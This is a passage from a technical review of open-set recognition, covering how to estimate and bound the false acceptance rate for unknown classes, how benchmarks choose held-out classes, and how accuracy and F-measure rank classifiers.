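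$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2q_K(1-q_K)}{m}}.$$

With 10,000 of each, a FAR of 0.25 and $\alpha=0.10$, this is 3.8 percentage points. At $\alpha=0.01$ it is 32 points, and reducing it to 3.8 points would take about 70 times as much data.

### A guarantee that uses an upper limit on the unknown share

In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) use the identity to choose a threshold. Their motivating example is a survey of freshwater insects. Biologists have labelled specimens of the species of interest, but each new sample also contains other species. The biologists may be able to estimate the share of these other species from experience.

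The method needs a labelled set without unknown inputs, an unlabelled set that contains a share $\alpha$ of them, and an anomaly detector that gives higher scores to stranger inputs. The classifier accepts an input if its score is at most the threshold $x$. Let $F_0(x)$, $F_m(x)$ and $F_a(x)$ be the shares of known, unlabelled and unknown inputs that it then accepts. The identity gives

$$F_a(x)=\frac{F_m(x)-(1-\alpha)F_0(x)}{\alpha}.$$

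A program estimates $F_0$ and $F_m$ from the two sets and calculates $F_a$ at every observed score. It then picks the highest threshold at which the estimated FAR does not exceed a target $t$, because a higher threshold means fewer false rejections.

With $n$ examples in each set, the FAR at the chosen threshold is at most $t+\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

$$n>\frac12\ln\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2.$$

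The last factor comes from the division by $\alpha$. If the estimates of $F_0$ and $F_m$ are each off by at most $e$, the estimate of $F_a$ is off by at most $e(2-\alpha)/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.10$ that is $19e$, so to guarantee an error of at most 5 percentage points in the FAR, each measured curve must be accurate to within about a quarter of a point. For $\epsilon=\delta=0.05$, the formula requires about 7,900 examples in each set when half the inputs are unknown, 315,000 when a tenth are, and 35 million when one in a hundred is.

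An upper limit $\alpha'$ can replace $\alpha$ if the anomaly detector is admissible, meaning that $F_0(x)\ge F_m(x)$ at every threshold, so it never accepts unknown inputs more often than known ones. Using $\alpha'$ then overestimates the FAR, which leads to a stricter threshold and more false rejections. Liu and colleagues expect most reasonable detectors to be admissible. One exception is the Mahalanobis score that accepted 95% of known ImageNet images but 99% of a set of nature photographs. With that score, overestimating $\alpha$ makes the FAR look lower than it is.

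Unlabelled data alone give only a lower limit on $\alpha$, whereas the guarantee needs an upper limit. Because the FAR cannot be negative, $\alpha$ is at least $1-F_m(x)/F_0(x)$ at every threshold. In the worked example this gives 7.4%. If a stricter threshold accepts 50% of known inputs and 45% of all inputs, the lower limit rises to 10%. It equals the true $\alpha$ only if some threshold accepts known inputs but no unknown ones, and 9s that look exactly like ordinary 4s make that impossible. In 2018 Liu and colleagues had found no method certain to provide an upper limit. Their extended version, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), compares nine estimators of $\alpha$ and reports that several give results usable in practice, though those estimates do not come with the guarantee.

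In the 2018 experiments, Liu and colleagues used an Isolation Forest, which scores a point as anomalous if a few random splits of the data are enough to separate it from the rest. They first drew artificial data with nine features. Unknown inputs differed from known ones in three or four features, chosen at random for each input. The program knew the true $\alpha$. With a target FAR of 2%, the average FAR over 100 runs was:

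| $\alpha$ | 100 examples per set | 1,000 examples per set | 10,000 examples per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.0% | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| 0.05 | 17.4% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| 0.10 | 9.3% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.20 | 5.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% |

The method missed its target mostly when the data contained few unknown inputs, as in a set of 100 examples with $\alpha=0.01$, which contains about one. The theorem also requires far more examples than the runs needed. At $\alpha=0.10$, it would have required about 860,000 per set to guarantee what the runs achieved with 10,000.

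With a target of 5%, the FAR was close to the target on the larger standard datasets. False rejections ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% on datasets from the UCI repository and were higher on images, especially MNIST, because the forest separated the digits poorly. Overestimating $\alpha$ by one percentage point or less raised false rejections by between 1 and 34 points.

The guarantee covers only future unknown inputs from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled set, though their share of the data may change. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for insects but inappropriate for adversaries. In intrusion detection, an attacker can change methods after the designer has set the threshold, and last month's traffic is then of little use for estimating the FAR.

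### Unknown inputs spread evenly over open space

A designer without unlabelled inputs can assume where unknown inputs will fall. Fang and colleagues do this in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* with an auxiliary domain, an artificial distribution that keeps the known inputs unchanged and adds unknown inputs evenly wherever known inputs never occur.

The construction starts from a distribution $U$ over the whole feature space, such as a uniform one. Let $r(x)$ be the density of known inputs divided by the density of $U$. The auxiliary domain weights each point by $r(x)$ where this is positive and by a constant $\beta$ where it is zero, then rescales the total to one. If $U$ puts a share $u$ of its probability where $r$ is zero, the implied share of unknown inputs is

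$$\alpha=\frac{\beta u}{1+\beta u}.$$

In a space of 100 square units with known data in 10 of them, $u=0.9$. Setting $\beta=1$ then means assuming that 47% of inputs are unknown, and setting $\beta=0.123$ means assuming that 10% are.

This is very close to Scheirer's approach of treating all places in open space alike. The false acceptance rate (FAR) in the auxiliary domain is the share of open space that the classifier accepts, so it has the same numerator as open space risk. It at least measures errors, but like the volume ratio, it changes when a transformation stretches the feature space.

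Fang and colleagues prove that a classifier trained on this basis approaches the lowest achievable total error at a rate close to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples, apart from a term that a suitable setting can make small. The main assumptions are that:

- the feature space is closed and bounded;
- the auxiliary domain covers every place where real unknown inputs can occur;
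- the set of allowed classifiers contains one that separates known from unknown inputs perfectly, and is rich enough to combine its rejections with the labels of any other.

Under these assumptions, the real unknown inputs need not be uniformly distributed, because a classifier that rejects all of open space makes no false acceptances wherever in that space they fall.

With finite data, the trained classifier may still accept part of open space, so the difference between uniform and real unknown inputs matters again. Fang and colleagues' bound on the gap between the estimated and the true error therefore includes a term for this difference, and more labelled data do not reduce that term. The $1/\sqrt n$ rate describes how training improves the classifier, but it doesn't estimate the classifier's FAR.

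The theorem's conditions also cannot all hold if taken literally. The theorem requires $r$ to belong to the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of a Gaussian kernel, a class of very smooth functions. A function in this class that is zero throughout any region of positive volume is zero everywhere, but the construction needs $r$ to be zero in open space and positive near the data. The rate is therefore at best a guide to cases that meet the conditions approximately.

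The accompanying algorithm, auxiliary open-set risk (AOSR), works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the known classes and use its second-to-last layer as the feature space.
2. Draw random points uniformly in that space, by default three times as many as there are training examples.
3. Score each point with an Isolation Forest for how much it resembles the known data, and by default treat a tenth of the points as unknown.
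4. Train a new network with one extra class, "unknown", on the real examples and the weighted random points.

The forest replaces the density-ratio estimator of the theory because that estimator's running time grows with the square of the number of points.

Fang and colleagues first tested AOSR on two crescent-shaped classes in the plane. They drew unknown inputs uniformly from the rest of the plane, so the assumption was true by construction, and accuracy approached 100% at 15,000 training examples. They then trained on MNIST digits and compared macro-averaged F-measures, which average the F-measure over the ten digits and "unknown". With uniform noise images as the unknown inputs, AOSR scored 0.953 and the best competitor 0.859. With handwritten letters, AOSR fell behind, scoring 0.825 to the competitor's 0.850. Increasing $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.16 improved the results on letters but lowered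 them on noise, so the best setting depends on the kind of unknown input.

### Generated unknown inputs

Evenly spread points rarely resemble anything a camera or scanner would produce, but generative networks can produce more plausible examples. *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal et al., 2018) starts from real images of known classes and alters them until a classifier no longer recognises them.

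They train an encoder $E$, which turns an image into a short vector $z$, and a generator $G$, which turns a vector back into a realistic image. A separate classifier, trained on the $K$ known classes, gives raw scores $c_1,\dots,c_K$. For a real image $x$, the program starts at $z=E(x)$ and searches for a vector that minimises

$$\lVert z-E(x)\rVert^2+\ln\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{c_i(G(z))}\right).$$

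The distance term keeps the new image similar to the original, and the second term pushes down the scores for all the known classes. With six known digits, the second term is 5.0 if one raw score is 5 and the rest are $-3$, but only 0.26 if all six are $-3$. The generated images become training examples for an extra class.

Averaged over five random class splits, the method's AUROC on MNIST was 0.988, compared with 0.978 for a softmax threshold. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the scores were 0.910 and 0.886. On CIFAR-10, the method scored 0.699, compared with 0.677 for the softmax threshold and 0.695 for OpenMax. The 0.004 gain over OpenMax is small compared with the standard deviation between splits, which was about 0.04. An earlier method that generated mixtures of known classes had helped on digits but not on natural photographs.

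These results support using generated images for training, but the images would be misleading as a test set for estimating the FAR. Neal and colleagues have no perfect test for whether an image is unknown, so they use low scores from the known-class classifier instead. The search therefore favours images that a threshold on that classifier would already reject. It moves away from the unknown inputs that matter most for the FAR, such as a 9 that the classifier confidently classifies as a 4.

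Generated images may also not resemble the unknown classes. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition* that samples generated for unseen classes often fall outside the true distribution of those classes. Better image quality does not solve this, because a realistic image can still show something the classifier never encounters in use.

### The risk of a single decision

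An assumed distribution can also help judge individual decisions by an existing system. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, consider systems that compare an input with a gallery of known people, whales or topics. The system accepts the input if its features point in nearly the same direction as one of the gallery's prototypes. Their method, MPRisk, leaves the decision unchanged and scores how likely it is to be wrong, so that a person can review doubtful decisions.

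Like Sharma and Mourya, Erlygin and colleagues assume that the directions of unknown inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere. They also assume that each known class forms a cluster around its prototype and that half of all inputs are unknown. Bayes' rule then gives a probability $P_0$ that the input is unknown. If the system has accepted the input, the risk of false acceptance is $P_0$, and the risk of misidentification is the total probability of the other known classes. If the system has rejected it, the risk of false rejection is $1-P_0$. For rejections, they add a penalty for blurred or otherwise poor inputs, because a damaged image of a known person can lie far from every prototype.

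These probabilities depend on the assumption that half of inputs are unknown. If an input's features are nine times as likely under the known classes as under the uniform distribution, $P_0$ is 10% under that assumption, but 1.2% if only a tenth of inputs are unknown. Accepted inputs rank in the same order by $P_0$ under either assumption, so the method is better suited to ranking decisions than to estimating a FAR.

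The final score is a weighted sum of the four terms, with weights tuned on labelled validation data that include errors on unknown inputs. The evaluation uses the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if the score picks out errors perfectly, 0 if it does no better than chance, and negative if it does worse. On IJB-C, a face dataset, with the system's FAR set to 0.2, MPRisk scored 0.91 and HolUE, an earlier method from the same group, scored 0.73. With equal weights, MPRisk fell to 0.31. Much of its success therefore comes from tuning on labelled errors rather than from the uniform assumption. MPRisk had the best or joint best result in all 12 tests on images and audio.

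Results on text were mixed. On Yahoo Answers, a dataset of questions sorted by topic, nearly all errors were false rejections, and tuning shifted the weights towards them. The AUROC for detecting false acceptances dropped to 0.20, far below chance. Turning the scores into error probabilities was also unreliable. The average gap between predicted and observed error rates was 2 percentage points on IJB-C, but 42 on DBPedia, another text dataset. MPRisk does not estimate the FAR, which is a setting in these experiments, and setting it requires labelled unknown inputs.

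### Signs that an assumption has failed

An impossible estimate is the clearest warning that an assumption is wrong. For example, with $q=0.88$, $q_K=0.95$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the mixture identity gives a FAR of $-0.45$. With 10,000 examples in each set, this is about six standard errors below zero, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. Either $\alpha$ is too low or the known inputs have shifted.

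The estimated FAR should also never fall as the threshold becomes more lenient. Liu and colleagues tried forcing their estimates to follow this rule and stay between 0 and 1, but this did not improve the method. In the artificial data with $\alpha=0.10$ and 10,000 examples per set, it raised false rejections from 9% to 43%. The correction also hides invalid values that would warn of a bad estimate, so a designer should look at the uncorrected curve first.

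A plausible result is much weaker evidence, because a wrong estimate can still be a possible rate. The dirty scanner led to an estimate of 0.25 when the true rate was 0.43. The designer can check for such a shift by mixing labelled known digits into the normal stream. With 2,000 of them, the standard error of $q_K$ is about half a percentage point, small enough to detect a fall from 95% to 93%.

A designer who assumes or generates a distribution of unknown inputs can compare it with real unknown inputs that the classifier has rejected. If the real inputs form tight clusters in open space, an assumption that unknown inputs are spread evenly is wrong. If a second classifier can easily tell generated images from rejected real ones, the generated images are a poor substitute. Passing such a check does not confirm that the distribution is right, because the check leaves out the unknown inputs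 that the classifier accepted.

Labelling a few accepted inputs fills that gap. In the worked example, a random sample of 500 accepted inputs should contain about 3 unknown ones if $\alpha=0.08$, 14 if $\alpha=0.10$ and 68 if $\alpha=0.20$. Labelling rejected inputs also helps check $q_K$. If $\alpha=0.10$ and the classifier still accepts 95% of known inputs, about 75 of every 200 rejected inputs should be known digits. If the scanner has lowered that rate to 93%, about 105 should be.

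## Building a test from held-out classes

Before a classifier goes into use, its designer usually has no real unknown inputs to label. The common substitute is to keep some labelled classes out of training and count how often the classifier accepts them. Scheirer and colleagues made such classes a requirement for any open-set test. Without them, every rejection counts as an error. Suppose one digit classifier accepts everything and labels 98% of the known digits, 0 to 5, correctly, while another rejects 5% of them. The first scores higher on a test that contains only those digits, even though it would accept every 9.

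Scheirer and colleagues took the negative images for their object tests from a second collection because Torralba and Efros had found that every collection has its own biases, including in the images it uses to represent "the rest of the world". A classifier can score well on images from the same collection by learning these biases. Scheirer and colleagues also recommended testing with several numbers of classes and several amounts of data. They suggested replacing the usual leave-one-out validation with "leave-most-out", in which the classifier trains on only a small share of the classes.

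### The procedure

A complete test has six steps:

1. Choose the known classes, as close as possible to those the classifier must recognise in use.
2. Choose negative classes, if the training method needs them.
3. Choose some held-out classes for validation, if any setting, such as the threshold, depends on examples of unknown inputs.
4. Choose different held-out classes for the test, and keep them away from training, pretraining and tuning.
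5. Train the classifier, fix every setting, and run it on new images of the known classes and the held-out test classes. Record the FAR for each held-out class separately.
6. Repeat with other choices of classes, and report the spread as well as the average.

A designer working with digits might train on 0 to 5, use letters as negatives, set the threshold with 6s and 7s, and test on 8s and 9s. The designer would then assign the digits differently for the next round.

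The last step matters because the FAR often varies more between classes than sampling error alone explains. The earlier digit classifier has a FAR of 40% on nines and 5% on each of the other three unknown digits. If the test has 1,000 images of each digit and all 4,000 are treated as independent, the average FAR of just under 14% has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. But the four class rates have a standard deviation of 17.5 points, so if the four digits are a sample from a larger set of possible unknown classes, the standard error is $17.5/\sqrt4$, or about 9 points. More images of the same four digits would reduce the first standard error but leave the second almost unchanged.

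There are 210 ways to choose six known digits out of ten, and most papers test five. Those five splits share many of their held-out digits, so they provide less information than five independent tests would. Each split also requires training a new classifier, so the average across splits describes a training method. The classifier that is eventually used is trained on every available class and has not been tested this way.

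When two methods run on the same splits, the designer should report how much the difference between their scores varies across splits, because one method can beat the other by a point on every split even if both scores vary by ten points from split to split.

### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues proposed a number, openness, to describe how open a test is:

$$\text{openness}=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\times|\text{training classes}|}{|\text{testing classes}|+|\text{target classes}|}}.$$

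The target classes are those the classifier must identify. Openness is 0 for a closed problem and approaches 1 as the number of testing classes grows. In one of the 2013 experiments there were 88 target classes and 88 testing classes, and the number of training classes varied from 30 down to 3:

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2\times30}{88+88}}\approx0.42,\qquad 1-\sqrt{\frac{2\times3}{88+88}}\approx0.82.$$

These are the published 42% and 82%, but they depend on which classes are counted. The 30 and 3 training classes include only the negative classes, and adding the positive class to each would give 41% and 79%. Each machine in the experiment also recognised only one class at a time, and counting one target class instead of 88 gives 18% and 74% for the same 30 and 3 training classes.

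The formula can even give a negative result. Suppose a classifier has to recognise only the digit 4, trains on the digits 0 to 5, and is tested on all ten. With one target class, six training classes and ten testing classes, its openness is

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2\times6}{10+1}}\approx-0.04.$$

Geng and colleagues found the same fault with 3 target, 10 training and 15 testing classes. They argue that openness should depend only on the training and testing classes, and replace the formula with

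$$O^*=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\times|\text{training classes}|}{|\text{training classes}|+|\text{testing classes}|}}.$$

The digit example then has an openness of 13%. The two formulas agree whenever the classifier has to recognise every class it trained on. They differ for the 2013 experiment, where the corrected values are 29% and 74%. A comparison of openness between papers therefore has to use the same formula for all of them.

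Geng and colleagues call their corrected formula only "relatively more reasonable", and it still assumes that every training class reappears in the test. If a designer trains on six digits and 26 letters and tests on all ten digits, the formula gives $-0.23$ for the 32 training classes and 10 testing classes. Researchers should therefore state whether their class count includes negative classes.

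A larger problem is that openness depends only on the number of classes. Replacing the digits 6 to 9 with four kinds of clothing, which are much easier to tell from digits, would leave the openness at 13%.

Adding unknown classes may also have no effect on the FAR. In a face test, Scheirer and colleagues kept 12 known people and raised the number of strangers from 18 to 82, with 14 images of each person, which raised openness from 24% to 52%. Suppose a classifier accepts all 168 images of the known people and 5% of the strangers' images. Its FAR is 5% with either number of strangers, but the expected number of false acceptances rises from about 13 to 57, so the F-measure falls from 0.96 to 0.85. A curve of F-measure against openness can therefore slope downwards even when the FAR stays the same.

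### How the main benchmarks choose unknown classes

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that results depend much more on which classes are unknown than on openness. They credit the usual suite of small-image tests to Neal and colleagues' 2018 paper on counterfactual images. As an alternative, they propose the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which divides unknown classes into easy and hard ones by their similarity to the known classes. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, designed three tests, P1 to P3, that include negative classes. For a field test, Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set Plankton Recognition*, used images of microscopic organisms from the Baltic Sea.

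The table compares the designs. Its openness column uses the corrected formula and leaves out negative classes.

| Test | Known | Negative | Unknown | Openness | Choice of unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10 | 6 | – | 4 | 13% | Random, from the same ten classes |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | – | 10 | 33% | From CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | – | 50 | 63% | From CIFAR-100 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | – | 180 | 57% | Random, from the same 200 classes |
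| Semantic Shift, ImageNet | 1,000 | – | 1,000 easy or 1,000 hard | 18% | By similarity to the known classes |
| Semantic Shift, birds | 100 | – | 100 | 18% | Other species, grouped by similarity |
| Semantic Shift, cars | 98 | – | 98 | 18% | Other models, grouped by similarity |
| Semantic Shift, aircraft | 50 | – | 50 | 18% | Other variants, grouped by similarity |
| P1 | 116 | 67 | 166 | 24% | Dogs known, non-animals unknown |
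| P2 | 30 | 31 | 55 | 28% | Hunting dogs known, other four-legged animals unknown |
| P3 | 151 | 97 | 164 | 19% | Known and unknown classes from the same broad categories |
| Zooplankton | 12 | – | 3, plus 5 rare ones | 13% | In rotation |
| Phytoplankton | 40 | – | 10 | 6% | In rotation |

The small-image tests split classes into known and unknown at random, so some splits are harder than others. A CIFAR-10 split with cats known and dogs unknown is probably harder than one with all the animals in the same group. Such differences may explain why Neal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across splits. The number of unknown classes seems to matter less. Vaze and colleagues found almost identical results on CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, although CIFAR+50 has five times as many unknown classes and nearly twice the openness.

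The Semantic Shift Benchmark uses collections in which a class has a clear definition, such as a bird species or an aircraft variant. Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, report results for many training methods on it. One of them is SpHOR, from the group's earlier paper *SphOR* (2025), which trains a network to form compact and well-separated classes on a sphere. The table gives AUROC in percent, using softmax confidence as the score:

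| Training method | Birds, easy | Birds, hard | Aircraft, easy | Aircraft, hard | Cars, easy | Cars, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.2 | 68.4 | 76.9 | 75.1 | 87.5 | 79.5 |
| SpHOR | 80.8 | 72.2 | 84.4 | 78.0 | 90.3 | 81.4 |

SpHOR's result is 6 to 9 points lower with hard unknowns than with easy ones. Its lead over ordinary training also shrinks, from 7.6 to 3.8 points on birds and from 7.5 to 2.9 on aircraft. The choice of unknown classes can even change which score looks best. On SpHOR's features, a score called PostMax beats softmax confidence on both birds and aircraft when the unknowns are easy, but loses to it when they are hard.

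Standard deviations for the results in this table are at most 1.3 points, but they come from three training runs on the same choice of classes. They do not include the variation between class splits, which the 4-point figure for CIFAR-10 measured. A plus-or-minus figure means little unless readers know what changed between runs.

Palechor and colleagues control similarity with WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts that also organises ImageNet's classes. In P1, the unknowns are meant to be easy to reject, because dogs and non-animals share few visual features, but the knowns are meant to be hard to classify, because many dog breeds look alike. In P2, the known and unknown animals share features such as fur. The unknowns in P3 are meant to be the hardest to reject, yet P3 has the lowest openness of the three.

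Because the test includes negative classes as well as unknown ones, these protocols can separate what a classifier has learned to reject from what it rejects without having trained on it. Palechor and colleagues found that two methods trained with negatives did well on the negative classes but considerably worse on unknown ones, so a FAR measured only on negative classes would have been too optimistic.

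Researchers do not agree on how to measure similarity between classes. Vaze and colleagues describe their ImageNet groups as based on semantic similarity, but Palechor and colleagues object that the criteria are unspecified and that the supplement mentions only visual similarity. They concede that their own method has a limitation too, since classes close together in WordNet may not look alike. A designer can partly avoid this dispute by publishing the FAR for each held-out class, so readers can group the classes as they like.

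### A field test with plankton

Automatic plankton cameras also photograph bubbles, fibres and species missing from the training data, and the species vary by region. Kareinen and colleagues therefore tested classifiers on 24,123 zooplankton images in 20 classes and 63,074 phytoplankton images in 50 classes. They rotated the held-out classes through five splits. They held out each zooplankton class with at least 50 images exactly once and used the five rarest classes as additional unknowns in every test.

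With one threshold for all classes, the best zooplankton classifier rejected 75.9% of unknown images on average, a FAR of 24.1%. The standard deviation across the five splits was 18.3 points. If the splits were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the average FAR would run from about 1% to 47%. The classifier's accuracy on known and unknown images together was 93.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Most test images belonged to known classes, so this combined accuracy barely reflects the uncertainty about the unknown ones.

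Across all methods and both ways of setting thresholds, the standard deviation of the rejection rate was 17 to 20 points for zooplankton and 5 to 13 for phytoplankton. The number of held-out classes may explain much of the difference. If the FAR varies between classes by the same amount in both collections, averaging over ten classes instead of three should cut the standard deviation from 18 points to about 10. The collections differ in other ways, so this is only a rough check.

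Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, divided the same two sources differently and added a freshwater collection, ZooLake:

| Collection | Known classes | Unknown organisms | Bubbles, debris and other non-target classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zooplankton | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Phytoplankton | 41 | 8 | 1 |
| ZooLake | 19 | 10 | 6 |

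In the zooplankton test, a confidence threshold of 0.90 would have accepted 28% of the unknown images. Images from a particular unknown category also tended to receive the label of a particular known one, so a biologist who counts organisms from the labels might report a bloom of one species when a different one had arrived. A table of held-out classes against the labels they receive shows this pattern, which an average FAR does not reveal.

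Chen and colleagues repeated their experiments with five random seeds, changing only which images they drew into simulated plankton communities. They kept the trained classifier and the held-out classes the same, and they describe the repetitions as a check on resampling. The resulting spread is not comparable with Kareinen and colleagues' spread across class splits.

### Pretraining on the "unknown" classes

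Many classifiers start from a network already trained on a large image collection. If that collection contains the held-out classes, the network has learned features that distinguish them, so they are no longer unknown in the sense the test requires.

Vaze and colleagues built an ImageNet test whose unknown classes come from ImageNet-21K-P, a collection of about 11,000 classes that also contains the 1,000 known ones. One of the networks they compared, a vision transformer, detected unknown classes better than its classification accuracy would have suggested. But its developers had pretrained it on ImageNet-21K, including categories from both the easy and the hard unknown groups, before fine-tuning it on the known classes. Vaze and colleagues note that it benefited from this pretraining. Its result therefore cannot show whether the transformer design is better at rejecting classes it was not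 trained on.

The same risk exists for the bird test, because ImageNet includes many kinds of birds. Bahavan and colleagues instead started from a network trained on Places-365, which is labelled by type of scene. Its photographs may contain cars and aircraft, but its labels do not distinguish one model from another. *SphOR* reports results with and without ImageNet pretraining, which show how much the results depend on it. Training without pretraining is the best control, though a small collection may then produce a poor classifier.

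Checking for overlap is harder when the pretraining data have no labels. Chen and colleagues used a frozen network, DINOv2, which learned from a very large set of unlabeled images, so there is no list of classes to compare with the held-out plankton. If the pretraining images are available, the test designer can search them for close matches. If not, the designer can report that overlap is possible.

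A test whose held-out classes overlap with the pretraining data is still fairly realistic if the deployed classifier will use the same pretrained network and most of the unknown inputs will be everyday objects that also occur in that data. It is misleading for inputs that no dataset could have contained, such as a newly discovered species or a new kind of defect on a production line.

### Vision-language models and the label list

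A vision-language model learns from images paired with text. It classifies an image by picking the closest match from a list of written labels supplied by the user. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) finds that these models still rely on closed-set assumptions and remain vulnerable to inputs outside the expected classes. The paper disputes the assumption, made by some people, that the open-set problem disappears because the training data may include pictures of almost anything.

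A model that matches images to labels supplied by the user can still meet unknown classes, because the list of labels is finite. If the user supplies only "zero" to "five" and the model always picks the best match, it will label a 9 as one of those digits, even if it saw thousands of nines in training. Adding "nine" to the list makes the class known without retraining. An unknown class for these models is therefore one missing from the label list, rather than one missing from training as it is for an ordinary classifier.

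In a held-out-class test for a model that chooses from a list of labels, the designer leaves some classes off the list, shows the model images of them, and repeats the test with other lists. The report must include the exact wording of the labels, because the list determines which inputs count as unknown. A picture of a hunting dog is known if the list has "dog" but not "hunting dog", and "dog" is a correct answer. A picture of a greyhound is unknown if the list has "poodle" and "beagle" but no general term for dogs.

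Such a test measures how well the model rejects classes missing from the list, not how well it handles classes missing from its training data. A designer can rarely establish that a class was missing from training data gathered from across the internet. Photographs taken after the training data were collected help only if they show a new kind of object, because a new photograph of a familiar animal still belongs to an old class.

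### Tuning on the test's unknown classes

A test loses much of its value if the designer uses the held-out test classes to choose a threshold or a training setting. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and each measured AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest of the 20 scores will be, on average, 1.9 points above its true value, which is more than many published improvements.

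Palechor and colleagues complain that researchers who report a common form of the F-measure often optimise its thresholds on the test set and publish only the highest value. Palechor and colleagues' own protocols keep all unknown classes out of validation, so a designer has to tune on known and negative classes.

Kareinen and colleagues chose their thresholds on validation images that included the unknown classes. Class-specific thresholds can in principle be set using only images of known classes, but the researchers still used images of unknown classes to choose how strict these thresholds should be. They recommend a single tuned threshold only where examples of unknown classes are available. Their FARs are therefore likely to be too low for a designer who has no examples of the organisms to be rejected.

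Chen and colleagues used separate unknown classes for validation and testing. This simulates actual use better but leaves fewer classes for the test. With four held-out digits, for example, two might go to validation, so only two would remain to estimate the FAR.

The validation unknowns can also come from a different collection. Bahavan and colleagues tuned one parameter of their method this way, using images from other fine-grained collections as the unknowns. This keeps the test classes out of the tuning, but a setting that works well for telling birds from cars may not be the best for telling one bird species from another. Bahavan and colleagues raise a similar objection to a measure that sets its threshold with images from a different collection.

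### Image style mistaken for class

A classifier can reject an image because it shows a new class or because something else differs, such as the camera, lighting or background. Bahavan and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, in which new classes appear while the kind of image stays largely the same, from covariate shift, in which the images change but the meaning of the labels does not. Open-set recognition is about semantic shift, but tests that take unknown inputs from another collection often mix the two, so Vaze and colleagues designed their benchmark to isolate semantic shift.

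In the 2013 object test, only the negative test images came from ImageNet, so a classifier could have done well by rejecting anything that looked like an ImageNet photograph. Using ImageNet as a second collection prevented the classifier from exploiting one bias, but it introduced another difference between the positive and negative images.

A simple control is to add images of the known classes from the second collection. Suppose a classifier accepts 95% of known-class images from the first collection, 40% of known-class images from the second, and 20% of unknown-class images from the second. Of the 75-point difference between 95% and 20%, 55 points appear without any change of class. Within the second collection, the difference between known and unknown classes is only 20 points. Without the control, the test would show only the 75-point difference, which looks like good rejection of unknown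 classes.

The Semantic Shift Benchmark's bird, car and aircraft tests, P1 to P3 and the plankton tests each draw their known and held-out classes from a single collection, which removes many differences of style. Differences that go with the class itself remain. If the known birds live in forests and the held-out ones at sea, a classifier may reject the held-out birds because of the water behind them. It could then accept a seabird photographed in front of trees. A designer can check for this by cropping or replacing the backgrounds and measuring the FAR again.

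## Choosing the score and the threshold

A held-out-class test yields a label and a class score for every input. Researchers can summarize these results in many ways, and two summaries can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders. An example with ten test inputs shows why. Suppose five known inputs have top scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and the classifier mislabels only the one that scores 0.80. Five unknown inputs score 0.85, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. In the table, "correct classification" is the share of known inputs that the classifier both accepts and labels correctly.

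| Threshold | Known inputs accepted | Correct classification | FAR | Accuracy | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.53 |

### Accuracy and the F-measure

Accuracy is the share of all responses that are right, counting the rejection of an unknown input as right. At a threshold of 0.55 the classifier gives three correct labels and three correct rejections, so its accuracy is 0.6. If a share $\alpha$ of the inputs are unknown,

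$$\text{accuracy}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{correct classification}+\alpha\,(1-\mathrm{FAR}).$$

The best threshold therefore depends on the share of inputs that are unknown. In the example, where half are unknown, 0.87 and 0.65 tie for best. With the same scores and a tenth of inputs unknown, the best threshold in the table is 0.35, which gives an accuracy of 0.76. With nine tenths unknown, it is 0.87, which gives an accuracy of 0.94.

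When nearly all inputs are unknown, accuracy depends very little on how well a classifier recognizes the known ones. Scheirer and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is 99.9% accurate but finds only one in 100 positive images. A program that rejected every image would be only a thousandth of a percentage point less accurate. They add that averaging accuracy over classes does not help, because an open-set problem has no definite number of classes.

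They chose the F-measure instead. For several known classes, precision is the share of accepted inputs with the correct label, and recall is the share of known inputs with the correct label. At a threshold of 0.55 these are 3/6 and 3/5, and their harmonic mean is 0.55. Some papers calculate precision and recall for each class and then average them, which gives a different number. Correct rejections do not enter the formula, so many easy negatives can't inflate the score. But false acceptances lower precision, so the F-measure still depends on how many unknown inputs the test contains.

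The F-measure can also be highest at a lenient threshold. In the table, it peaks at a threshold of 0.35, where the classifier accepts three of the five unknown inputs. At 0.65, the classifier accepts only one, but the F-measure is slightly lower.

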